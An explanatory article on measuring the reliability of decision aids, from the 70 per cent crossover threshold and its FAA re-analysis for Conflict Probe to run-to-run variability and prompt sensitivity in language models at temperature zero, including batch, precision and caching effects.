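# Prompt sensitivity, run-to-run variability and the reliability of language-model decision aids

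## What a reliability figure means and how a language model's answers vary

A decision aid is a system that gives a person an assessment or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. *Separation Management*, a technical note from the US Federal Aviation Administration (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), describes two aids that American air traffic controllers had on their screens at the time. Conflict Alert uses each aircraft's present speed and heading to predict which pairs will come too close within the next two or three minutes, and flashes their labels on the radar display. Conflict Probe also uses the filed flight plans and predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. With both systems, the controller looks at the traffic, judges whether the warning is right, and decides whether to act on it.

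Such aids make mistakes, and researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have usually summed up the mistakes in one number. The reliability figure is the share of cases an aid gets right. A warning system has two ways of being right: a hit (a real conflict and a warning) and a correct rejection (no conflict and no warning). It has two ways of being wrong, a miss and a false alarm. So the figure is

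reliability = (hits + correct rejections) / (hits + correct rejections + misses + false alarms)

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) describes a cockpit alert built for a laboratory flying task. Of the 80 aircraft that crossed the display, 46 were on course to come within three miles. The alert sounded for 36 of those 46 and correctly stayed silent for 24 of the other 34, so it was right 60 times out of 80, a reliability of 75 per cent. For a second experiment, Wickens and Colcombe made the alert sound more readily. It then had 42 hits and 18 correct rejections, so its reliability was still 75 per cent, but it made 4 misses and 16 false alarms instead of ten of each.

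The reliability figure leaves out the mix of errors. This omission is well known, and human-factors researchers often report the mix separately. They still use the single figure a great deal, partly because of the idea of a crossover point, a reliability level (0.70 is the best-known value) below which people perform worse with the aid than without it. The figure also leaves out whether the aid would give the same answer to the same case a second time, which hardly matters for a cockpit alert but may matter a good deal for a language model.

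### Three senses of "reliability"

Part of the difficulty is that "reliability" has more than one meaning. In human factors, it means the share of cases an aid gets right, as above. In educational testing, it means consistency. *Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018), a guide from the testing organisation ETS, defines the reliability of test scores as their consistency across occasions, editions of the test and the raters who mark it. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too heavy every morning is very reliable in this sense. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) states that bias can damage the validity of a score but does not lower its reliability.

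Lee and Harris also stress that there is no single correct definition of a repetition. The investigator has to decide what may change between attempts, depending on what the scores are for. The strictest choice is to keep everything the same. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, calls this a *repeatability condition of measurement*. It requires the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and place, with the repeats close together in time. A looser choice lets the questions change, as when a student sits two editions of one exam.

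Engineers use "reliability" in a third sense, to mean performance over time. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that is now under revision, follows an international standard in defining reliability as how well an item can keep doing its job without failing, over a stated period and in stated conditions. It defines accuracy separately, as closeness to the true value, and robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances. Under these definitions, what human-factors researchers call reliability would mostly count as accuracy.

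A decision aid can be reliable in one sense and unreliable in another. If an aid gets every case wrong but gives the same answer each time a case is repeated, its reliability figure is zero and its repeatability is perfect. A warning system that is right 99 times in 100 but goes blank twice a week has an excellent reliability figure, but few engineers would call it reliable.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence, and that average accuracy on a benchmark provides too little of this to support the claim. The measurements they ask for include two that are directly relevant to language models, namely how often a system succeeds on every one of several repeated trials and how its performance changes when someone paraphrases or reformats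 the input.

### Fixed rules and sampled words

Neither measurement would show much for an aid like Conflict Alert. The program calculates future positions from current speeds and headings, so the same inputs produce the same warning. Its errors depend on the situation and recur if that situation is replayed. For example, when an aircraft is about to turn, its current heading is a poor guide to where it will be in two minutes. The controller also cannot reword the question, because the input is a set of numbers. Wickens and Colcombe distributed their alert's errors at random across aircraft, but each pass produced only one output, and pilots could not ask for another.

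A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The prompt is all the text the model receives, including instructions, case details and the question. The model processes text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. In Anthropic's Claude models, a token averages about three and a half English characters.

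Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out how an answer comes about. The model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and it computes a score for each of them as the possible next token. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, usually by a random draw in which each token's chance is its probability, and adds it to the end of the text. Then the model computes a fresh set of scores for the longer text, and so on until the answer is complete. The formula is

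probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature.

Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. Hydari and Iqbal illustrate it with a customer-service system that chooses one of four next steps, and for simplicity they treat each step as a single token. The table varies only the temperature, using the same scores throughout.

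| Next step | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The chance that two independent runs choose the same step is the sum of the squared probabilities in a column. It is about 76 per cent at a temperature of 0.5, 47 per cent at 1 and 32 per cent at 2. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software always takes the most probable token instead.

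A single different token can change everything after it, because the model computes each later token from the text so far. An assessment that happens to open with "Likely" will tend to go on to give reasons why the event is likely. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer also produce that reasoning token by token, so two runs have more places to diverge. Many of the differences are harmless, because the recommendation is what matters in a decision aid, and two answers can recommend the same thing with hardly a sentence in common.

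Run-to-run variability is change in a model's answer when exactly the same prompt is repeated. Lowering the temperature reduces it, but even a temperature of zero does not always remove it, because a provider's servers process many customers' requests together and the grouping can shift the scores very slightly. People who build decision aids also cannot always lower the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 return an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but its default. Users of OpenAI's GPT-5 models quoted a similar error message in a forum thread, *GPT-5 models*.

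Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answer when someone rewords or reformats the prompt without changing its meaning. One controller might type "Will these two aircraft come within three miles of each other?" and a colleague "Are these two aircraft going to pass less than three miles apart?" The facts and the correct answer are the same, but the tokens differ, so the scores differ before any random draw. A model that gives repeatable answers at temperature zero could therefore still answer the two controllers differently. In the examiners' terms, sending the same prompt twice is a repeat under fixed conditions, while rewording it is closer to setting a new edition of the exam. If the new wording changes the facts of the case, a different answer may be appropriate and does not count as prompt sensitivity.

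### Two aids that both score 80 per cent

Because answers can vary in these ways, an aid has a case-level success rate, which is the probability that it is right on a particular case, taken over reruns and rewordings. This rate resembles what Lee and Harris call a true score, the average of a test taker's scores over repetitions of the test. In both cases, someone has to specify which repetitions count. The success rate over reruns of one prompt can differ from the rate over all the ways operators might phrase the question.

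The reliability figure is the average of the case-level success rates over all cases, and very different sets of rates can have the same average. Suppose two invented aids each choose between two possible answers, and let p be the success rate on a given case. Aid A is always right on 80 per cent of cases (p = 1) and always wrong on the rest (p = 0), while Aid B has p = 0.8 on every case. If runs are independent, two runs on a case agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², since they can be both right or both wrong. Three runs are all right with probability p³, and a majority of the three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

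| | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in a single run | 80% | 80% |
| Two runs agree | 100% | 68% |
| Three runs all right | 80% | 51.2% |
| Majority of three right | 80% | 89.6% |

A test that asks each case only once cannot tell the two aids apart, however many cases it includes. On 1,000 cases drawn at random, either aid will get about 800 right, and that count will vary by the same amount from sample to sample. Asking each case a second time does distinguish them, because Aid A will repeat all 1,000 of its answers while Aid B will change about 320. Each of those changes is a flip, a move from a right to a wrong answer on the same case or the reverse.

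A real aid probably lies somewhere between A and B. It might, for example, be right 95 per cent of the time on four-fifths of cases and 20 per cent of the time on the rest, which also averages 80 per cent. Two runs would then agree 86 per cent of the time. The majority answer from three runs would be right 81.5 per cent of the time, hardly better than a single run. Voting helps only on cases where the aid is right more often than not, and on the hard fifth it lowers the success rate from 20 per cent to about 10.

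The reasoning here depends considerably on the assumption that runs are independent. Suppose a case has a success rate of 0.8 because the aid always answers correctly under four of five common wordings and always wrongly under the fifth. An operator who uses the fifth wording could get the same wrong answer ten times in a row and would discover the problem only by rewording the question.

If an operator sees one answer and knows only that the aid is "80% reliable", the chance that the answer is right is 80 per cent with either aid. If the operator asks again and gets the same answer, that chance rises to 94 per cent with Aid B (0.64 divided by 0.68), assuming independent runs, but stays at 80 per cent with Aid A. If the second answer differs, which can happen only with Aid B, the two answers are equally likely to be right. An operator who learns to recognise the cases that Aid A gets wrong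 can in principle avoid all of its errors, but Aid B has no such cases to recognise. An operator who has only the reliability figure cannot know whether the aid behaves like A or B, and so cannot know whether a matching second answer is further evidence that the first is right.

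## The 70 per cent threshold for imperfect aids and its re-analysis

Designers nevertheless use the single figure to judge whether an aid is worth having. The best-known crossover point, 0.70, comes from Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon's *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), which pooled the results of earlier experiments. "Diagnostic" means that the aid judges the state of the world, as a conflict alert does.

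A poor aid can do harm even though people could ignore it. One explanation, from Wickens and Colcombe, is that people may keep depending on an aid even when they would do better without its advice. An aid also takes attention, because a pilot has to look away from flying to check each alert. If the aid often misses things, the pilot has to keep watching the traffic as well.

### How Wickens and Dixon reached 0.70

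According to Rein and colleagues, who redid the analysis for the FAA five years later, the original analysis included only studies that met four conditions. Users had to be able to see all the raw data that the aid worked from, and they had to have encountered the aid's errors in training or at least know that it made some. The study also had to compare an imperfect aid with no aid and report enough detail to calculate the aid's reliability.

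Wickens and Dixon gave an impact score to each of the 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance in the qualifying studies. A comparison scored 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. (By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time.) A few comparisons from studies with several reliability levels scored 2 or −2. For example, if people did worse with an 80 per cent reliable aid than with none, and worse again with a 60 per cent reliable aid, the first aid scored −1 and the second −2.

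Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line to the impact scores, with reliability as the predictor. The line sloped upwards and crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77.

Sources disagree on how many studies lay behind the line. The paper's abstract gives 20. Rein and colleagues count 16, although the nine they kept and the eight they name as dropped add up to 17. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey count 22 in *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, a 2012 conference paper. Some of these counts may be of experiments and others of publications. The discrepancy does not affect the regression, which used the 35 comparisons, but it suggests that people have cited the threshold more often than they have checked it. The cited value also varies a little. In the same year as the original analysis, Wickens and Colcombe cited that analysis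 for a threshold "around r = .75".

### The re-analysis for the FAA

In 2012 the FAA was considering whether to show Conflict Probe's warnings on the main radar display. The warnings appeared only on a second screen, which controllers use for flight data, and controllers generally thought that too many of them were false. The agency wanted to know how accurate the program had to be, so Rein and colleagues re-examined the earlier experiments.

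They kept the four conditions for inclusion but replaced the impact scores, because statistical significance depends heavily on how many people took part. In their data, an aid for helicopter pilots improved performance by 0.97 standard deviations in one comparison, without reaching significance. An aid in an artificial detection task produced a significant improvement of only 0.43. Impact scoring would give the larger benefit a 0 and the smaller one a 1. Rein and colleagues used the size of the effect instead, in the form known as Cohen's d:

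d = (average performance with the aid − average performance without it) / standard deviation of performance

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large, and a negative value means that people did better without the aid. Rein and colleagues dropped studies that had no comparable unaided condition, or that compared the unaided condition only with an average over several aids. They added three others and ended up with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. The line they fitted was

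d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

which crosses zero at 0.65. For an aid that is right 80 per cent of the time it gives a large benefit (d = 1.05), and for one that is right 60 per cent of the time a modest harm (d = −0.37).

The individual results lie far from this line. Reliability accounted for 24 per cent of the variation in effect size. Among aids that were right between 64 and 67 per cent of the time, the effects ran from −0.78, in a simulation of flying an unmanned aircraft, to 3.23, in an artificial search task. Rein and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate how much the crossover point depended on their particular set of comparisons. They refitted the line a million times, each time to 34 comparisons drawn at random from the original 34, allowing repeats. The middle 95 per cent of the crossover points ran from 0.39 to 0.72.

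This interval is very wide, and it is probably still too narrow because the bootstrap treated the 34 comparisons as independent, although several came from the same study and sometimes from the same participants. The lower part of the interval is also an extrapolation, because no aid in the data was right less than 60 per cent of the time.

There is even less evidence of harm. Only nine comparisons had negative effects, four of them statistically significant, and all nine came from two studies. The same research group ran both studies using similar tasks, and Dixon and Wickens co-wrote both. None of the 24 comparisons from the other ten studies was below zero, so those studies alone would not show a point at which benefit turns into harm. The 2007 analysis and the re-analysis share nine studies, including the two with negative effects, and draw most of their evidence of harm from the same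 experiments. The closeness of 0.65 to 0.70 is therefore weak confirmation.

Poor aids may still do harm, but few of the studies tested an aid bad enough to test this fairly. When Rein and colleagues removed the two most influential results, better aids still generally helped more, although the crossover point moved to 0.62. The data cannot support a cut-off precise enough to approve an aid at 72 per cent and reject one at 66.

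### Sensitivity and the mix of errors

Signal detection theory, which began as a way to analyse how people detect faint signals, offers a fuller description of an aid. It starts from the four outcomes of the previous section: hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. The hit rate is the share of real events for which the aid sounds, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-events for which it sounds. The theory supposes that the aid's evidence varies along a scale, with one bell curve for events and another for non-events, and that the aid sounds whenever the evidence passes some threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, measures how well the aid can tell events from non-events. This distance is called d′ ("d-prime") and has nothing to do with Cohen's d. It can be calculated from the two rates:

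d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.75) is about 0.674. An aid that detects 75 per cent of events and gives false alarms on 25 per cent of non-events is right 75 per cent of the time, whatever the proportion of events. Its d′ is 0.674 − (−0.674), or about 1.35, the value Wickens and Colcombe give for their version of the threshold.

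This conversion works only when the two error rates are equal. A designer can reduce misses by lowering the point at which an aid sounds, but this adds false alarms and doesn't improve the aid's ability to tell events from non-events. The percentage correct also depends on how common events are. The table below compares the two cockpit alerts that Wickens and Colcombe built with two aids from the FAA data, one from a detection task by Hitchcock and colleagues (2003) and one from a search task by St. John and Manes (2002). The values of d′ follow from the hit and false alarm rates.

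| Aid | Cases right | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Alerts that are true | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit alert, balanced errors | 75% | 78% | 29% | 78% | 1.3 |
| Cockpit alert, more false alarms | 75% | 91% | 47% | 72% | 1.4 |
| Hitchcock and colleagues | 95% | 40% | 3% | 40% | 1.6 |
| St. John and Manes | 95% | 95% | 5% | 66% | 3.3 |

The aid in the detection task missed most of the events it was meant to detect. It was still right 95 per cent of the time because events were rare and it usually stayed silent. Its d′ was closer to that of the cockpit alerts than to that of the other 95 per cent aid.

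The mix of errors also changes what people do. Researchers distinguish compliance (acting when the aid sounds) from reliance (not acting when it is silent). In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, one of the two studies that account for all the harm in the FAA data. Thirty-two students had to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and press a key whenever it went out of range. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two had aids that were right on 48 of 80 trials, or 60 per cent. One aid's 32 errors were all false alarms, and the other's were all misses. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

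The students' own ability to detect failures (d′) was 3.03 without an aid, 2.04 with the aid that gave false alarms, and 2.61 with the aid that missed failures. The last figure was not significantly different from having no aid. Students with the aid that missed failures evidently kept a close watch, because they caught about 95 per cent of the failures it missed. False alarms damaged reliance as well as compliance. When the alarm was silent, students who had received false alarms tracked the target less well than those with a perfect aid, apparently because they had stopped trusting the silence.

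False alarms may not always be the worse kind of error. When Wickens and Colcombe made their cockpit alert sound more readily, pilots complied less readily, but their accuracy and their performance on the flying task both improved. The tasks differed, and the cockpit alert's errors were much less one-sided.

Rein and colleagues also tested hit rate, false alarm rate and positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are true), but none was clearly better than the percentage correct at predicting the benefit of an aid. Neither hit rate nor positive predictive value had a statistically reliable relationship with benefit. A higher false alarm rate went with less benefit in the full data, but removing four influential comparisons reversed the trend.

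### Conflict Probe passes and fails

Rein and colleagues then applied their criterion to Conflict Probe, using tests that FAA engineers had run on recorded traffic from the Washington and Chicago control centres. Real traffic contains few conflicts because controllers prevent them, so the engineers shifted the recorded flights in time until enough aircraft came close together. Two aircraft were in conflict if they were less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically. Conflict Probe almost never missed a conflict completely, so the engineers treated late warnings as misses.

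Correct rejections were much harder to define. Conflict Probe is silent about nearly every pair of aircraft in the sky, and nobody would give it credit for all of them. In the Washington tests the engineers counted any pair that came within 25 miles and 4,000 feet of each other at the same moment, which gave about 17,000 encounters. In Chicago the limits were 30 miles and 5,000 feet, and there were about 11,000. Many of these pairs would not interest a controller in the slightest, and two aircraft 24 miles apart are an example that Rein and colleagues give. They therefore calculated reliability in two ways. The best case used the usual formula, with every correct rejection included. The worst case gave no credit for correct rejections:

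worst-case reliability = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

| Test | Best case | Worst case | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, existing software | 91.8% | 10.4% | 91.6% | 8.2% | 10.5% |
| Washington, experimental settings | 96.4% | 19.2% | 91.0% | 3.5% | 19.8% |
| Chicago, without route rule | 87.6% | 11.9% | 93.9% | 12.6% | 12.0% |
| Chicago, with route rule | 94.8% | 24.4% | 98.9% | 5.3% | 24.5% |

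Each Washington figure is the best result from multiple runs, 30 of which used experimental settings. Each Chicago figure comes from a single run.

Conflict Probe's reliability is far above 0.65 in the best case and far below it in the worst case, and both values fall outside the interval around 0.65. Both calculations use the same software and traffic.

The last row of the table shows how this happens. Its percentages imply that, in every 1,000 encounters, there were about 17 hits, 52 false alarms, 931 correct rejections and hardly any misses. Conflict Probe was therefore right 948 times in 1,000 if all the correct rejections are included, but only 17 times in 69 if none are. Counting only the 80 or so most relevant correct rejections would put it almost exactly on the 0.65 criterion, and counting about 105 would bring it to 0.70. So whether it meets the criterion depends on what counts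 as an encounter, and the engineers chose their definition to get a manageable set of non-conflicts. A Conflict Probe that never gave a warning would have scored about 98 per cent on the best-case formula, higher than the real one.

The Chicago analysis also excludes encounters involving flights that, under the route rule, are well off their assigned routes. This is reasonable, because a warning about an aircraft that has left its route is not really the program's mistake. Still, some of the rise from 87.6 to 94.8 per cent reflects a change in which cases counted.

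The same ambiguity affects the threshold. Some of the 12 studies reported no correct rejections, while in others correct rejections made up as much as 95 per cent of events. Rein and colleagues acknowledge that the reliability figures behind their threshold of 0.65 and the earlier one of 0.70 mix best-case and worst-case calculations, so it is unclear which of Conflict Probe's two figures should be compared with these thresholds.

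They recommended asking controllers which encounters matter, and crediting the program for not alerting only when the lack of an alert gives the controller information. They also thought positive predictive value might be the easiest measure to explain to controllers. For instance, the experimental settings in Washington cut the number of false alarms per true warning from about nine to about four. But they had no cut-off to offer for positive predictive value.

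### Later evidence on the threshold

*Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Willems, Masalonis and colleagues, 2016) describes a follow-up FAA simulation in which eight air traffic controllers each worked 12 sessions. One aim was to find out how reliable the alerts had to be, but technical problems kept the relevant settings the same throughout, and controllers experienced low alert reliability more often than intended. They still accepted Conflict Probe on the radar display, and it improved their performance, although they found its many lower-priority yellow alerts a nuisance. With eight participants and a compromised design, this is modest evidence, but it counts against Rein and colleagues' worry that even an aid that is right 80 or 90 per cent of the time might harm experts who already perform well.

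Onnasch and colleagues tested the threshold region more directly. They had 65 engineering students do three simulated flying tasks at once, one of which was to spot malfunctions on four gauges. One group had no alarm, and the others had alarms that were 68.75, 75, 87.5 or 93.75 per cent reliable. All four alarms, including the one just below 70 per cent, helped students catch malfunctions. However, eye tracking showed that students with the 68.75 per cent alarm came to look at the gauges about as much as those with no alarm. They also lost their early lead on another task. Onnasch and colleagues take this as partial support for a cut-off near 70 per cent. That is fair if the cut-off marks the point where an aid stops saving effort, but the results are not evidence that performance on the aided task gets worse. Their percentages are also hit rates. The 68.75 per cent alarm signalled 11 of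 every 16 malfunctions, and its correct silences were not counted, so the figure is not directly comparable with a reliability calculated from all four outcomes.

A bad aid need not mislead people if they can tell how bad it is. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021) reports that people made nearly the best possible use of an aid that was close to chance, but used the aid much less efficiently as it improved. Better aids still helped them, but less than they could have.

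The largest later synthesis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, but did not estimate a crossover point. On average, people using an AI system did better than people alone (by 0.64 standard deviations) but worse than the better of the two working alone (by 0.23). The combination tended to outperform both when people alone were more accurate than the system, but to do worse than the system when the system was more accurate.

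In one experiment in that synthesis, the system was right 73 per cent of the time in each of two tasks, which used the same interface and the same pool of participants. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the system, so they gained from it but would have done better to follow it every time. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the system. The two aids are equally acceptable under the 70 per cent rule, but only the bird task gives a reason for having both a person and a system. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the advice.

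Other recent work has moved away from the single figure. In *Human operators’ blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors*, a 2022 meta-analysis, Schuler and Yang found that people followed an aid without checking the raw data more often as its alerts and silences became more trustworthy. They recommend that researchers report all four outcomes, not just the overall success rate. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, extended the analysis to checking. People followed alerts blindly about seven points more often for each ten-point rise in the share of true alerts, and accepted silence blindly about nine points more often for each ten-point rise in the share of correct silences. People checked for themselves more when the aid was worse. If people respond separately to these two properties, a threshold that combines them will probably depend on the balance between them.

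### What the threshold holds fixed

Each point in the FAA regression pairs one reliability figure with one effect on performance. This makes sense only if the aid's rules and alarm setting stay the same during use, the task stays the same (including whatever else the person is doing), and the cases resemble those that produced the figure. Laboratory experiments can meet all these conditions. Some researchers did change an aid's reliability partway through a session, but the regression cannot represent such a change. It also cannot distinguish an aid that always fails on the same cases from one that might fail on any of them (Aid A and Aid B in the previous section), because no experiment in it needed to give an aid the same case twice.

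Outside the laboratory, only the device was reasonably stable, and even Conflict Probe had dozens of settings under test. The case mix changed with the time of day, the airspace and the analyst's definition of an encounter. The effect of a given percentage depended on the user's skill and workload. Many of the reasons a single figure is unsatisfactory for language models therefore already applied to simple alarms.

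The reliability of a language-model aid is less certain, because a figure measured with one wording of a question may not hold for another. If an aid is right 80 per cent of the time for half its users and 60 per cent of the time for the other half, who phrase their questions differently, its overall reliability is 70 per cent. The FAA line gives a small benefit of 0.34 at that overall figure, but 1.05 for the first half of the users and −0.37 for the second. The line is too uncertain to take these numbers literally, but an aid could pass the test on average and still leave half its users worse off.

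## One prompt sent many times at temperature zero

Users who word a question identically may still get different answers. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw between tokens, so in theory the same prompt should always produce the same text. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, using Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba that anyone can download and run. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generated 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random had less than an 8 per cent chance of being the same.

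All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", which are both true because Queens is part of the city. The other differences came later in the text. When the company changed the server's arithmetic so that the result for one request no longer depended on how many others the server was handling, all 1,000 answers were the same.

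### How other people's requests change an answer

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Many models run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, which keeps the equivalent of two to three decimal digits, and they add up long lists of numbers for every token.

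Servers handle requests in batches because the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most models work most efficiently on many requests at once. The batch size rises and falls with traffic, and the small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, change their method to suit it. With a large batch, each GPU core can compute a whole sum by itself. With a small batch, that would leave cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum between several cores and then adds the subtotals. Grouping the same numbers differently can change the rounding. Thinking Machines Lab shows the effect with a single matrix multiplication, in which the first row of the result changes depending on whether the GPU computes it alone or with 2,047 other rows.

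Small numerical differences between runs usually have no visible effect, because the most probable token stays the same. They can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the probabilities at a point where two answers to the same question diverged. In one run "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 per cent, and in the other "have" led "know" by 46.65 to 46.64 per cent. At temperature zero even that tiny lead determines the next word, and the texts differ from there on.

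A kernel is batch-invariant if it gives bit-for-bit the same result for a request whatever the batch size. Ordinary kernels are not batch-invariant, and according to Thinking Machines Lab this is the main reason nearly all language-model services give varying answers at temperature zero.

An individual user sees variation because the other users' requests differ. A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would give exactly the same answers twice. Yuan and colleagues give a version of a more familiar explanation, in which a GPU's thousands of threads (streams of calculation that run at the same time) add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Rounding does make the total depend on the order of addition, and some GPU programs do add numbers in order of arrival, but the kernels that a language model typically uses to produce an answer do not. When Thinking Machines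 Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) provides good independent support for this. It describes tests in which a server handled one request at a time and reused nothing from earlier requests. The researchers ran 80 multi-step tasks twice in each of ten set-ups, at temperature zero. All 277,280 tokens and their probabilities matched. If racing threads were an important cause, some should have differed. The distinction also matters in practice because engineers can fix the order of a sum without slowing every thread to the same pace.

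### Near ties

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much the probabilities themselves vary. They tested four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of processor. They ran each of ten questions from a general-knowledge test 50 times in batches of 2, 4, 8 or 16, alongside other questions chosen at random.

About 90 per cent of the token probabilities varied by less than 0.01 per cent over the 50 runs, and only about 1 per cent varied by as much as 5 per cent. The large variations were in tokens with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8, though the paper's abstract gives a wider range of 0.1 to 0.9. Variation grew with batch size but was similar for all the models and processors.

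The explanation lies in the formula that turns scores into probabilities. The scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the same change in score matters much more in the middle of the range. With only two candidate tokens, the formula reduces to

probability of the first token = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

where g is the first token's score minus the second's. If g rises by 0.1, a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.525, while a probability of 0.99 becomes only 0.991.

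At temperature zero, a shift in token probabilities, however large, changes the text only if the top two tokens swap places. A token that falls from 0.75 to 0.70 is still chosen. Probabilities are unstable between 0.2 and 0.8, but the text can change in only a small part of that range.

### Precision, hardware and caching

Hardware, as well as traffic, can alter the arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The largest effect was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 set-ups was 9.15 percentage points in the 16-bit format BF16, 5.74 points in FP16, a slightly more precise 16-bit format, and zero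 in the 32-bit format FP32.

Nine points is only about three problems on this test, which has 30. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was about one point. The texts were much less stable than the scores. In BF16, more than 90 per cent of the 500 answers diverged at some point between set-ups, compared with 2.2 per cent in FP32. FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues offer a compromise that stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32, which uses 34 per cent less memory than FP32 and keeps divergence below 3.4 per cent.

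Caching has a similar effect. When a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, as successive turns of a conversation do, most servers reuse their stored calculations for that text. Those calculations may have added numbers in a different order than a fresh calculation would, so the results can differ. *Same Request, Different Answer* reports tests of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters working as an agent, carrying out tasks in several steps. Caching changed the course of 37.4 per cent of the tasks with the model in its 16-bit form, and 82.5 per cent with a version compressed to four bits. These changes were not due to chance either, because the runs repeated exactly when the researchers restored the cache to the same state. Users cannot normally see or reset that state.

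The same tests indicate roughly how close the top two tokens' scores must be for caching to change the model's choice. In the four-bit model, caching changed the choice at 19 of the 42 positions where the top token's score led the runner-up's by less than 0.1, which makes the top token at most about 10 per cent more probable. It changed none of the 8,038 choices where the lead was more than 3, which makes the top token at least 20 times as probable.

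Serving software also affects results. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, has a setting that stores whole past conversations and is on by default. Repeating the run changed the result on 1 of 80 tasks with the setting off and 31 of 80 with it on. *Same Request, Different Answer* also cites an earlier comparison in which changing the serving software alone shifted benchmark scores by as much as 16.6 points. A reliability figure for a decision aid therefore applies to the model as run with particular hardware, number format, serving software and cache settings, not to the model in general.

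### Different text and a different verdict

The final answer changes far less often than the text. The clearest measurement is in *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tested two models on 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero under three levels of load: eight problems at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. Qwen3-30B's text changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33. Llama-3.1-70B's text changed on 484 and its final answer on 16. Each model's accuracy moved by only 0.3 percentage points.

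An older study found much more instability. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models on eight multiple-choice tasks, ten times each, at temperature zero. On some tasks, accuracy was up to 15 points higher in the best run than in the worst. The table compares two of their GPT-4o results with the newer ones.

| Test | What varied | Cases | Text changed | Answer changed |
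|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xin and colleagues, Qwen3-30B | Server load, three levels | 1,319 school maths problems | 60% | 2.5% |
| Xin and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B | Server load, three levels | 1,319 school maths problems | 37% | 1.2% |
| *Same Request, Different Answer*, Qwen2.5-7B in four bits | Caching on or off | 500 school maths problems | 45% | 2.4% (flips only) |
| Atil and colleagues, GPT-4o | Ten reruns on a hosted service | 165 European history questions | 91% | 19% |
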